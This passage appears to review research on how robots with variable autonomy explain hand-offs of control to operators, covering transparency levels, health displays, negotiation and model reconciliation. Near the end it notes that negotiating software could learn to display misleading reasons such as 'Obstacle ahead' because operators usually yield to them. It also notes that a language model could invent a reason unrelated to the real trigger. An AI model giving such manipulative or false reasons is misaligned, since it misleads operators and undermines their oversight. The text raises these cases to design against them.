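An operator can know who has control without knowing why it changed, or the reverse. A notice that the robot is now under joystick control doesn't explain the switch. If the screen mentions only a blocked doorway, the operator may assume that the software is still working on the problem, and the robot will stand still because nobody is driving it.

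Researchers define transparency and explainability in different ways. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, treats transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that defines transparency more broadly, as any honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the person who receives it. Under that definition, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access, so a plain mode display could count towards explainability without giving any reason.

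### Who needs to know what

*Who's in charge here?* (Methnani and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on robots with variable autonomy and concludes that it mostly overlooks transparency and explanation, or doesn't consider them explicitly. A paper that never mentions transparency can still describe a screen that shows the current mode. Chiou and colleagues' switcher, for example, announced each new level of autonomy but gave no reason for the change.

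The survey proposes that designers ask what the human-robot team's mission is, who needs information, what information they need, why they need it, and how the system can provide it.

What a message should include depends partly on the mission. In a search for survivors, a message about a blocked doorway should probably include how long the detour takes. In a routine inspection, the risk of damaging the robot may matter more. The table lists answers to the other four questions for the search robot, using the five groups of people in the draft standard.

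| Who | What they need | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Current mode, next change and its reason | To respond to a hand-off | Screen or voice |
| Rescue worker or survivor near the robot | Whether the robot may start moving, and whether it is recording | To stay safe and know about the camera | Light, sound or label on the robot |
| Safety certifier | Evidence that the switching rule works as specified | To judge whether the robot is fit for use | Test reports and possibly source code |
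| Accident investigator | The events and the software's internal decisions before the accident | To find the cause | Time-stamped log |
| Lawyer or expert witness | The investigation's findings and the manufacturer's quality procedures | To give evidence or settle a claim | Reports and company records |

The draft standard rates transparency separately for each group, from 0 for none to 5 for the highest achievable level. A robot with an excellent log and a cryptic screen could therefore score well for investigators and badly for operators. Each level has a requirement that the system either demonstrably meets or doesn't, so the rating can be tested. But meeting a requirement doesn't show that the information helps anyone, because an operator may not have time to ask why the robot did something, even if it can answer.

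Verhagen cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of studies on explainable AI test how well the explanations work for people.

### Three levels of detail

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts a system's messages into three levels by what they help a person understand. It builds on Endsley's division of situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

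At the blocked doorway, the robot could add one message for each level. The times in the table assume a person reads four words per second and a synthetic voice speaks 2.5.

| Level | Message added at this level | Total words | Time to read | Time to hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Joystick control now. Robot stopped on its way to room 12." | 11 | 2.8 s | 4.4 s |
| 2 | "An object that is not on the map blocks the doorway." | 22 | 5.5 s | 8.8 s |
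| 3 | "The gap on the left is probably wide enough. The detour takes about two minutes." | 37 | 9.3 s | 14.8 s |

The reason given at level 2 should keep the operator from switching straight back to self-navigation, because the robot would get stuck again. The predictions at level 3 help the operator choose between the gap and the detour. A stationary robot can wait 15 seconds for this, but if the robot will hit a pipe in three seconds, the operator has time to read level 1 at most and none left to react.

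Operators may need less detail than this in a conflict for control. For example, when an operator stops the robot at a hazard sign while the software's goal is still the centre of the room, a level 2 message such as "Progress is too slow" adds little, because the operator already knows that the robot has stopped. The level 1 message "Next: drive to the centre of the room" is more useful because it shows the operator that the software has the wrong goal. The operator can then correct the goal on the map instead of repeatedly taking back the joystick.

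In experiments with the model's levels, the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best results. DST Group, the Australian government's defence research organisation, reviewed past studies and found no clear answer to how much information a system should give, or what kind. In a study by Mercado and colleagues, people rated a system as more usable when it gave its reasoning and uncertainty, but in one by Stowers and colleagues (2016), adding uncertainty lowered the usability ratings.

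The operator's workload may explain some of the difference. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe US Army experiments in which people supervised a convoy of a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. Software suggested route changes when something unexpected happened. Short written reasons for these suggestions reduced misuse of the automation, but superfluous information worsened people's performance. The search robot's operator is similarly busy, watching a camera picture and answering a radio.

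### A health bar for the robot

Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, tested a display that shows how well the robot is doing without explaining why. They borrowed the idea from video games, where a coloured bar shows how close a character is to dying. Their software estimated the robot's ability to carry out its task on a scale from 0 to 1. The bar was green above 0.7, amber between 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5, with gradual transitions between the colours. Either laser noise or rough ground could turn it red, so the operator still had to work out what was wrong.

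Eight people drove a simulated robot among obstacles and over uneven ground, once with the bar and once without. Only they could change the level of autonomy. They also judged whether pairs of objects were the same, but were told to put the driving first.

| Average per run | With health bar | Without health bar | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 174 s | 175 s | No |
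| Share of time with health below 0.7 | 62% | 78% | No |
| Manual control while health was below 0.7 | 65% | 45% | Yes |
| Manual control overall | 49% | 40% | Unclear |
| Correct answers about object pairs | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 100 | 81 | 80 | No |

It is unclear whether the overall share of manual control differed significantly, because the paper's table gives a p-value of 0.00 while its text reports no significant difference. The table's t-values don't help resolve this, since all of them are listed as 2.36, which is the threshold for significance with eight participants rather than a test result.

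The bar changed how people switched as well as how they felt about the robot. When the robot was in poor health, people with the bar drove it themselves for more of the time. It is harder to say whether they switched better. The robot spent less time in poor health, but a difference of that size could easily be chance among eight people, and nobody finished faster. Ramesh and colleagues also seem to have used one arena for the runs with the bar and another for the runs without it. If so, differences between the arenas could account for some of the results.

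The bar also took attention away from the other task. Participants gave about two wrong answers out of 21 with the bar, compared with about one out of 24 without it. Ramesh and colleagues had expected the bar to make it easier to decide when to switch, but they suggest that it gave people one more thing to look at. The workload questionnaire didn't show this effect.

Most participants preferred having the bar. One said that without it, "I had to actively use my brain" to notice when the robot needed help. Three thought its colours sometimes didn't match the robot's state. One of them found red and green clear but didn't know what to do when the bar was amber.

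Afterwards, participants rated three possible versions of the display, each more detailed than the last. Four of the eight rated the simplest version highest for how easy it was to know when to change levels. Six rated each more detailed version at least as high as the one before for how easy it was to understand why. These are opinions about designs in a questionnaire, but they suggest that one display may not serve both purposes well. A single colour can prompt a switch at a glance, and text could explain the reason to an operator who has time to read it.

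The operator's experience may matter too. People who often drove remote-controlled vehicles found the simplest version less helpful for knowing when to switch. Novices said they relied more on the colours, and experienced operators tended to want more information. Ramesh and colleagues report this preference as significant in one place and not significant in another, so it needs a larger test. Barnes and colleagues found that gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's attention repeatedly affected how people worked with the Army's software. They recommend fitting training and decision support to the individual.

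### Who starts the hand-off

An operator who presses the button to take over already knows that the mode is about to change, and usually knows why. When the robot starts the hand-off, the operator at first knows neither, so the robot's messages should matter more.

In *Transparency-Based Action (TBA) Model for a Simulated Teleoperated Mobile Robot* (2025), participants drove a simulated robot through a changing office environment, using teleoperation and a more autonomous navigation mode. Higher transparency improved performance and acceptance when the robot started the switches between modes, but made little difference when the person did.

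The experiment tested the software's switches and the operator's switches separately, but mixed-initiative control combines them. If the result carries over, the search robot could announce and fully explain the software's switches and only confirm the operator's. In Chiou and colleagues' office building, the robot would then have had only three or four switches to explain per run.

### Robots that ask questions

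A robot can also ask its operator for information. *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) compared a simulated robot that only gave information with one that also asked for it. The task resembled a military cordon and search, in which soldiers seal off an area and search it. Participants had to classify targets while working with the robot.

Lakhmani also varied whether the display covered only the robot's own decision-making or also showed its prediction of how the person would decide. For the search robot, the first kind of display might show "Left corridor: shorter route", and the second might add "Operator expected to inspect the stairwell first".

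Participants rated the robot that asked questions as more animate, likeable and intelligent, but they missed more targets when working with it. A design team that relied on ratings alone could therefore choose the robot that made people worse at their main task.

Having to respond to the robot also reduced correct identifications, but only when the display showed just the robot's own decision-making. Perhaps people could answer more easily when they saw what the robot expected of them. The same information might help in a dispute over control, because operators could see a wrong prediction about them before the software acted on it. Lakhmani's experiment did not involve such disputes, so this is a conjecture.

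### Explaining who should decide

Verhagen tested explanations at the moment software passes a decision to a person. The 72 participants supervised a software agent that searched a simulated burning building with 14 offices for victims. Each participant worked with two versions of the agent, one more autonomous than the other. The agent handed over moral decisions, such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim, rather than steering.

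The agent gave each situation a score from 0 to 6 for its moral sensitivity. It decided alone if the score was low and passed the decision to the participant if it was high. Participants could overrule this and reassign the decision either way. For the rescue of a critically injured victim, the score was:

M = 6.47 − 0.050 R − 1.91 L − 0.48 D

Here R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. L is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. Verhagen derived the numbers from 54 people's ratings of situations that expert firefighters helped design.

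The less autonomous agent handed the participant any decision that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5. If the temperature is above the threshold, the victim is far from the source of the fire, and 40 minutes remain, the score is 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47, so the less autonomous agent asks the participant and the other decides alone. The score rises as time runs out, so the less autonomous agent starts to ask when about 59 minutes remain, and the more autonomous one when about 29 remain.

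Verhagen divided the participants into three groups, each with a different explanation of why the agent kept a decision or passed it on.

| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| Basic | The situation, the options, who should decide and the moral sensitivity score |
| Contributions | The same, plus how much each feature of the situation raised or lowered the score |
| Consequences | The same as the basic version, plus possible good and bad results of each option |

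The contributions compare the current situation with an average one. If the average time before collapse were 75 minutes, a remaining time of 40 minutes would add 0.050 × 35 = 1.75 points to the score. This shows the participant why the software handed over the decision, but is little help in making it. A list of consequences is more helpful for the decision because it describes what could happen to the victim and the firefighters, but it doesn't explain how the software arrived at its score.

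Verhagen reports that people preferred being more involved to having a more autonomous agent, and took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the potential consequences. This is a reason for a robot to explain what is at stake when it hands an operator a hard choice, though taking more responsibility doesn't necessarily mean making a better decision.

These explanations would also be hard to reproduce on a search robot. Verhagen wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, knowing what could happen in the simulated building. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to predict them. The participants came from the university and personal contacts, and most were between 25 and 34 years old. Firefighters, who already know what a collapsing roof can do, might gain less from the explanations.

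Verhagen worked with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade on TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), a system for a real robot. It proposes where to go next, explains the proposal and drives there by itself. Verhagen compared it with teleoperation through interviews with people who used both, ratings by people who watched videos, and the assessment of one firefighting expert. Verhagen concludes that TEAMS can help where poor visibility makes it hard to steer by camera. The comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contribute, because TEAMS also takes over the driving. Testing the same robot with its explanations switched off would separate the two effects.

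### When the reason is wrong

A robot's explanation can be useful even when it is mistaken. If the laser scanner detects a hanging plastic sheet and the software classifies it as a wall, the robot may stop and display the message "A wall blocks the doorway." There is no wall, but the operator learns the robot's actual reason for stopping, and can see the sheet on the camera and drive through it.

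A reason does more harm when it is unrelated to what triggered the switch. A language model connected to the camera might generate the message "The floor ahead looks unstable" because the picture shows cracks, although the switcher had only detected slow progress. The operator would then avoid a safe floor and learn nothing about the actual problem. The draft standard's definition of transparency rules out such messages because it requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. A switcher with a few fixed rules can easily meet this requirement by displaying the rule that applied, even if a message such as "Slow progress for ten seconds" is clumsier.

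Reasons that are usually right can still make operators careless. Suppose it takes five seconds to check a reason against the camera picture, and acting on a wrong one wastes a minute. If checking always catches the mistake, skipping it saves time on average only when fewer than one reason in 12 is wrong. The operator has no easy way to know whether the robot's error rate is that low, and a well-written message doesn't help them tell.

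One remedy is for the software to state how certain it is. Verhagen calls this a confidence explanation and says it helps people decide whether to trust the system. But it adds words, and the usability results of Mercado and Stowers suggest that people don't always welcome information about uncertainty. It also depends on the software estimating its own errors well. If the scanner can't detect glass, for example, the software may report a glass door as an open doorway with high confidence.

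More specific messages make mistakes easier to spot. "Stopping for an obstacle" could be true of almost anything, while "Stopping for a person on the left" is plainly wrong if the camera shows a coat stand. This helps an operator who can take the joystick, but it may not help someone who has no controls. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) tests how specific a self-driving car's explanations should be when its perception makes errors, and questions whether the high transparency that other groups need is any use to passengers. A survivor lying next to the search robot has no controls either, and may be frightened to hear that its scanner is unreliable.

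### Before, during and after a transfer

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) argues that partly automated cars need transparency mainly because the driver has to take over at certain stages of the journey. In cars that can handle every situation themselves, transparency is mostly for building trust and comfort. A search robot with variable autonomy is closer to the partly automated car. It can send messages at several points around a hand-off, and each point suits different content.

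| When | Most useful content | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | Who may take control, and under which conditions | The operator may forget it |
| Seconds before the transfer | The coming change, its reason and the options | Interrupts the operator, sometimes for a change that turns out to be unnecessary |
| During the transfer | The new mode and any immediate danger | No time for a reason |
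| After the transfer | The full reason | Too late to prevent a wrong first response |

A briefing before the mission can shorten later messages. Barnes and colleagues describe agreements that settle in advance whether the person's or the software's decision takes precedence. In one of their examples, an operator can overrule a missile defence system until a critical time limit, after which it acts automatically. Similarly, the search robot's operator could learn before the mission that the robot always stops by itself in front of an obstacle. Then, when the robot stops three seconds short of the pipe, the word "obstacle" is enough to explain why.

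Only a reason given a few seconds before the transfer can affect whether the operator accepts control. It has to be short, so it must be selective. *A Transparency Paradox?* draws on work by Mittelstadt and colleagues, who recommend explanations that pick one cause from several and contrast what happened with an alternative. At the doorway, the message "Blocked, and no other route found" gives one cause and tells the operator why the software is handing over control instead of taking a detour.

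How a message is delivered matters as much as its wording. *Robot Health Indicator* cites research in which people trusted visual information about a robot more than sound or text, but its own participants wanted a sound, or a bar that shakes or blinks, when the robot's health was low. Liang and colleagues found that silent messages are easy to miss. A spoken message is more noticeable but could drown out a colleague on the radio. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a survey that treats the interface as a separate problem from the explanation, calls the subject underexplored. For an urgent hand-off, a reasonable compromise may be a short tone and a change of colour at the edge of the camera picture, with the reason in text nearby.

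After the transfer, the operator can ask for details when there is time. Winfield and colleagues describe systems that answer "why did you do that?" in simple language, and suggest that a more advanced system could also answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations. An operator could use such questions during training to find out how the robot would respond to a lost radio link. They are less practical during a search, because the operator has to read or listen to each answer.

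These experiments don't show which timing works best. The health bar was on the screen throughout a run, and Verhagen's agents gave an explanation with each decision they kept or passed on. A simple, direct test would be to give one group of operators the sentence about the blocked doorway five seconds before the switch and another group the same sentence five seconds after, then compare what both groups did with the joystick in the next 20 seconds.

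Accident investigators need a different record from the one on the operator's screen. Winfield and colleagues compare this record to an aircraft's flight data recorder and want it to include details of the robot's internal decisions where possible. For a hand-off, the log should include the measurements and the rule that triggered the switch, as well as the sentence the operator saw. Investigators would need both the rule and the sentence to discover, for example, that the robot had displayed "The floor ahead looks unstable" when the rule was about slow progress.

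## Why do negotiation methods seldom give reasons, and could they?

When an operator and a robot's software negotiate over the level of autonomy, the operator usually learns what the software proposes but not why. Four designs show how far this criticism holds. Rothfuß tested negotiation with a simulated search robot and in a driving simulator, and Rothfuß and colleagues simulated a negotiation between a car and its passenger. *Negotiating Control* (Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou, 2024) proposes a design in which a learned controller and a set of logical rules both feed a module that negotiates the level of autonomy with the operator.

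| Design | Other side's proposal | Its firmness | Its reason | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothfuß, search robot | Shown | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Rothfuß, driving simulator | Shown | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Rothfuß and colleagues, simulated car and passenger | Sent | Sent | Not sent | Known to both |
| Bakirtzis and colleagues, no experiment | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

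None of these designs gives reasons, so the criticism is fair on that point, but they do show the operator something. In the robot experiment, six of the ten operators found the negotiating switcher more transparent than the original one, three found them equally transparent, and one found only the original transparent.

In the simulation with the passenger, each offer had an intensity that rose as a side came closer to conceding. A person could easily misread the highest intensity as a sign that the software would never concede.

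The operators couldn't give the robot reasons either. One wanted it to "understand that I was looking for the balls", which participants had to inspect, but could only use the buttons to keep choosing teleoperation.

The 33 drivers in the simulator chose a direction together with the software at each junction. They lost less time to traffic with the negotiating designs than with designs in which the driver or the software always decided. But they rated the negotiating designs as significantly less transparent than the one in which the driver always decided. Rothfuß concludes that people prefer to know for certain what the final decision will be. The lack of reasons could also have lowered the transparency ratings, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

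### Why the reasons are missing

The clearest cause, which Rothfuß states himself, is the form of the messages. In his general model of joint decisions, every action stands for the choice of an option, so neither side can simply state a fact. He also assumes that the software has to manage without the human's reasoning, because human reasoning is hard to model and to pass on to a machine. For symmetry, he assumes that the human has to manage without the software's reasoning too.

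The software's reasons are much easier to pass on, since the tested switcher responded only to poor progress and could have displayed "slow progress". Rothfuß notes that two people in an earlier experiment reached joint decisions through a limited channel that carried only touch, so people can agree without exchanging reasons, though they may agree on the wrong option.

The driving simulator shows how that can happen. The drivers saw the traffic at the next junction, while the software had data on the whole street grid but sometimes had false data about that junction. Suppose the road straight ahead is clear and a van on the left would cause a delay of 7.3 seconds, but the software has a false report of a truck straight ahead that would cause a delay of 29 seconds. The driver expects turning left to take 7.3 seconds longer than going straight, while the software calculates that going straight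 would take 21.7 seconds longer than turning left. If firmness depends on how many seconds each side expects to lose, the driver gives way first and the car waits behind the van needlessly. The message "Truck straight ahead" would have exposed the error, because the driver could see that the road was empty.

Rothfuß uses "persuasion" for junctions where one side has a strong preference and the other is almost indifferent. But one side could persuade the other only by sticking to its offer.

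Another stated cause is the risk of overloading the person. Rothfuß and colleagues argued in 2020 that an interface should present condensed, interpreted information instead of everything the software has. One operator in the later robot experiment complained of too much information, and another warned that someone concentrating on the task could miss a negotiation. The risk of overload is a good argument against long explanations, but a reason given in five or six words would still be condensed information.

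Lack of time is probably one reason Rothfuß left out explanations, although he doesn't say so. He gave the robot's operators a four-second deadline, which allowed two seconds for each of the two options. He generally recommends three seconds per option.

The choice of measurements may also help explain why negotiation methods seldom give reasons. This is an inference from the experiments, which mainly compared completion times, collisions, conflicts and workload. A message that takes two seconds to read would count against a method on most of these measures unless it prevented a collision. Rothfuß asked participants about transparency, and *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* had participants rate shared understanding, but in a study without negotiation. However, a person can rate a system as transparent and still be wrong about why it acted.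 A better check would be to pause the simulation and ask the operator why the software is requesting control.

Negotiation methods may also seldom give reasons because research on negotiation and research on explanations developed separately, though this is an inference. According to *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, earlier research on explanations mostly examined single exchanges between one person and one AI system. In *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Rothfuss, Schmidt and colleagues instead started from negotiation theory because it describes how people make decisions together, and they expected drivers to accept a system built on it. People usually give reasons when they bargain, but the later experiments reproduced only their offers and concessions.

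Chiou and colleagues had proposed reasons for each change as well as negotiation, but the collaboration with Rothfuß built only the negotiation.

The two fields are no longer completely separate. Rothfuß and Andreas Theodorou, who studies transparency, both co-wrote *Variable Autonomy for human-robot Teaming (VAT)*, a 2023 workshop paper. Theodorou also worked with Chiou on *Negotiating Control*, which calls transparency crucial but doesn't specify what the operator is told. This contact hasn't yet produced a tested design that gives reasons.

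### An obstacle that only the robot detects

Suppose the operator is driving the search robot along a corridor at 0.4 metres per second. A low pipe lies two metres ahead, below the camera's view but within range of the laser scanner. The software proposes self-navigation because it can plan a way around the pipe. The operator sees an empty corridor and refuses.

Under the rules of Rothfuß's tested switcher, the software contests control for at most 3.2 seconds, by which time the robot has travelled 1.28 metres. The operator keeps control, and the robot hits the pipe 1.8 seconds later. If the rules gave control to the software instead, the robot would avoid the pipe, but the operator still wouldn't know why the software had taken over and might take control straight back. Both rules decide who gets control without informing the operator that the pipe is in the way.

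The message "Low pipe ahead, below camera view" takes about 1.5 seconds to read, and it can change what the operator wants. Suppose continuing to drive by joystick is worth 1 if the corridor is clear and 0 if the robot hits something, while self-navigation is worth 0.6 either way. An operator who thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden obstacle values the joystick at 0.95 and refuses to hand over control.

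Now suppose the scanner reports 90% of real obstacles and gives a false alarm in 5% of clear corridors. After the message, the chance that there is an obstacle rises to:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 49%

The joystick is now worth only 0.51, so the operator prefers self-navigation. The disagreement ends without a concession because both sides now prefer the same option.

If the scanner gave false alarms in 10% of clear corridors, the chance of an obstacle would be 32% and the joystick would still be worth 0.68. The operator would then have good grounds to refuse self-navigation, although stopping to look might be better than either. The weight a reason deserves therefore depends on how reliable its source is, and the operator needs to learn how reliable that source is before the mission.

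A change of level can itself give the operator some information. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, one participant considered the predictive switcher more reliable because it hinted at problems before they were visible. But a switch alone doesn't show the operator what the problem is. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that designers of mixed-initiative robots should treat transparency and explainability as key concerns.

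### Negotiating with arguments

In argumentation-based negotiation, the parties exchange reasons as well as offers. *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* (Sycara, 1990) describes an early example, PERSUADER, which mediates labour disputes. The program can tell a union that higher wages would lead the company to cut jobs. If the union believes this, it may value the pay rise less.

*Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) gives an example with two software agents. One wants to hang a picture and needs a nail. The other has a nail but needs it to hang a mirror, so it refuses. The first agent replies that a screw and screwdriver would also work for the mirror, and offers both in exchange for the nail. The second agent still wants to hang its mirror, but it now believes it can do so without the nail. Without this argument, it would have had no reason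 to accept the screw.

Arguments can also lead to an option that neither side proposed at first. *ArgRE* (2026) describes software agents that negotiate the technical requirements for a system. A safety agent wants to allow up to 500 milliseconds for combining sensor data, so the system can check the data thoroughly. An efficiency agent objects that the planning cycle leaves only 30 milliseconds. A compromise of 265 milliseconds would still exceed this limit and would almost halve the time for checking. Because the objection includes its reason, the safety agent can propose a fast path of 30 milliseconds for 95% of cases and a thorough path for anomalies. The efficiency agent partly accepts, provided the thorough path runs separately and doesn't delay planning, and they agree in the next round.

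A similar exchange might produce a third option for the search robot. The operator wants to keep the joystick to inspect the wall, and the software requests control because of the pipe. If both give their reasons, the operator could steer while the software limits the speed near the pipe.

Arguments make the software harder to build. According to *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, the software has to work out whether a message contains a proposal, a claim or an argument, generate its own arguments, and decide when to use them. It usually also needs a way to revise its beliefs. For example, if an operator replies "I'm reading the sign", the software has to treat this as evidence that its goal is out of date. If it records only a refusal, the cause of the conflict over control remains.

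*A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) describes this approach as close to human negotiation but not yet mature, and reports that few programs have used it successfully. It also lists arguments that don't depend on facts about the situation, such as reminders of a past promise or promises of a future reward. In a hand-off, an operator might be more willing to give up the joystick if the screen added the promise "Joystick back after the pipe".

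### Explaining by correcting the operator's model

Arguments leave open which fact the software should mention, since its map may differ from the operator's in dozens of ways. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: Moving Beyond Explanation as Soliloquy*, offer a method for choosing. They assume that a plan puzzles a person because the person's model of the situation differs from the robot's. An explanation is a set of corrections, E, to the person's model, H. A complete explanation makes the robot's plan the best one in the corrected model:

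cost of the robot's plan in H + E = lowest cost of any plan in H + E

The shortest explanation uses the smallest set of corrections that meets this condition. Suppose the software proposes a 14-metre route through a kitchen. The operator's map also shows a 6-metre route along a corridor and a 10-metre route through an office. The robot has detected that both shorter routes are blocked, that someone has moved a kitchen chair, and that a cupboard is open.

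| Facts given to the operator | Best route in the operator's corrected model |
|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 6 m |
| Corridor blocked | Office, 10 m |
| Office blocked | Corridor, 6 m |
| Corridor and office blocked | Kitchen, 14 m |

The shortest complete explanation is therefore "Corridor and office blocked". The models also differ on the chair and the cupboard, but mentioning these wouldn't help the operator understand the choice of route. For the pipe, a single correction is enough.

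*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) later tested such explanations with people in a mock search-and-rescue task, where a commander outside worked with a partly autonomous robot inside. When an explanation needs several corrections, *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) orders them to limit the mental effort at each step.

The method needs an estimate of what the operator believes. If the software wrongly assumes that the operator has seen the pipe, it will leave out the one fact that matters. The original method also corrects only the person's model, because it assumes that the robot's is right. If the operator has found a hazard sign that is missing from the software's model, the software's model is the one that needs correcting. Argumentation allows this, so the two approaches could complement each other.

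Explaining isn't always worthwhile. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) points out that communication can be too burdensome, and *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) addresses the choice between explaining a plan and following one that the person already expects. A route that takes 10 seconds longer but needs no explanation may be better than a shorter one that takes 15 seconds to explain.

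### A hand-off with an offer, a reason and a deadline

A protocol for the search robot could combine these ideas with the existing negotiation method, as in the following untested sketch.

1. If the robot would reach the obstacle before the deadline, the software stops it first. The rescue team has given it permission to do this before the mission.
2. The software shows its proposal, the shortest useful reason and the time left, such as "Self-navigation? Low pipe ahead, below camera view. 6 seconds."
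3. The operator accepts or chooses one of a few replies, each linked to a button.
4. The software uses the reply to update its model and withdraws the proposal if it no longer applies.
5. If they still disagree, the concession rule decides who gives way.

| Operator's reply | Change in the software |
|---|---|
| "Accept" | Starts self-navigation around the pipe |
| "Inspecting" | Stops measuring progress towards the old goal until the operator drives on |
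| "I've seen it" | Leaves the operator in control and doesn't repeat the warning |
| "Nothing there" | Marks the detection as doubtful and asks the operator to check it before driving on |
| No reply | Follows the rule that the team chose beforehand |

Adding 1.5 seconds of reading time to Rothfuß's four-second deadline gives 5.5 seconds. If the robot kept moving, it would travel 2.2 metres in that time and hit the pipe, so it has to stop first. Limiting each side to one reason would keep the exchange from becoming a long argument.

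The additional messages needn't make the negotiation model too large. Two levels of autonomy and four possible reasons give eight messages, and the simulated car and passenger already had nine, from three directions and three intensities. But the values of the options would have to change when a reason is received, whereas the tested switcher calculated them only from the robot's progress.

The software also needs a rule for when to send a reason. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* describes models that assess whether the benefits of help outweigh its drawbacks and when missing information justifies a question. The software could make a similar comparison before sending a reason. If the operator would accept the proposal anyway, the reason can wait until after the hand-off.

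Bakirtzis and colleagues propose a design in which logical rules check whether the robot's behaviour conforms to social and ethical norms, and can override it if necessary. A rule that triggered an override could also supply the reason, because software can translate the rule into a short sentence. Bakirtzis and colleagues don't propose this use.

### Emergencies, persuasion and missing tests

Even a short reason is too slow if the robot can't stop in time, for example on a wet ramp. The software then has to act within the limits agreed beforehand and explain afterwards. A tone can give a rough reason at once if the operator learned in the briefing that it always means "obstacle".

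Reasons can also persuade an operator to make a mistake. Woodgate and colleagues note that people and systems may give explanations to justify their actions or persuade others, as well as to help them understand. The adaptive model from 2020 counts only the value to the software, so if it could choose any reason, it could learn to display "Obstacle ahead" because operators usually give in to that message.

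A designer can reduce this risk by allowing only reasons that come directly from the measurement or rule behind the proposal, and by never rewarding the software for winning a negotiation. Those limits wouldn't prevent sensor errors. The operator can report one with the "Nothing there" button, unless the supposed obstacle is outside the camera picture. In that case the operator could turn the robot to look, or ask for the distance reading.

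More transparency can also weaken a negotiation. Woodgate and colleagues cite work in which it reduced people's trust in agents that always cooperated. If the screen revealed that the tested switcher always yields within 3.2 seconds, operators could wait for it to yield every time. The software can give its reason for seeking control without revealing when it will yield.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine negotiation over a robot's level of autonomy with reasons for each side's position. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) probably comes closest. It describes MICoBot, a robot that negotiates with a person in ordinary language about who does each step of a long physical task. Both can ask questions, make suggestions and respond to the other's proposals. In user studies with 18 people, some conversations ran to more than 20 turns.

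*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that its method led to higher task success and a better user experience than a language model alone or other methods of dividing the work. This suggests that people can negotiate with a robot in words. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, and dividing up the steps of a task leaves much more time for discussion than a dispute over the joystick.

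A direct test could compare two versions of the same negotiating switcher, one that gives a short reason for each proposal and one that doesn't. In some runs, the software would detect a real obstacle that the operator couldn't see. In others, it would report a false one or pursue an outdated goal. Researchers could measure how often operators accepted correct proposals and rejected wrong ones. If the reasons increased acceptance of correct and wrong proposals equally, they would have made the software more persuasive without helping operators make better decisions.
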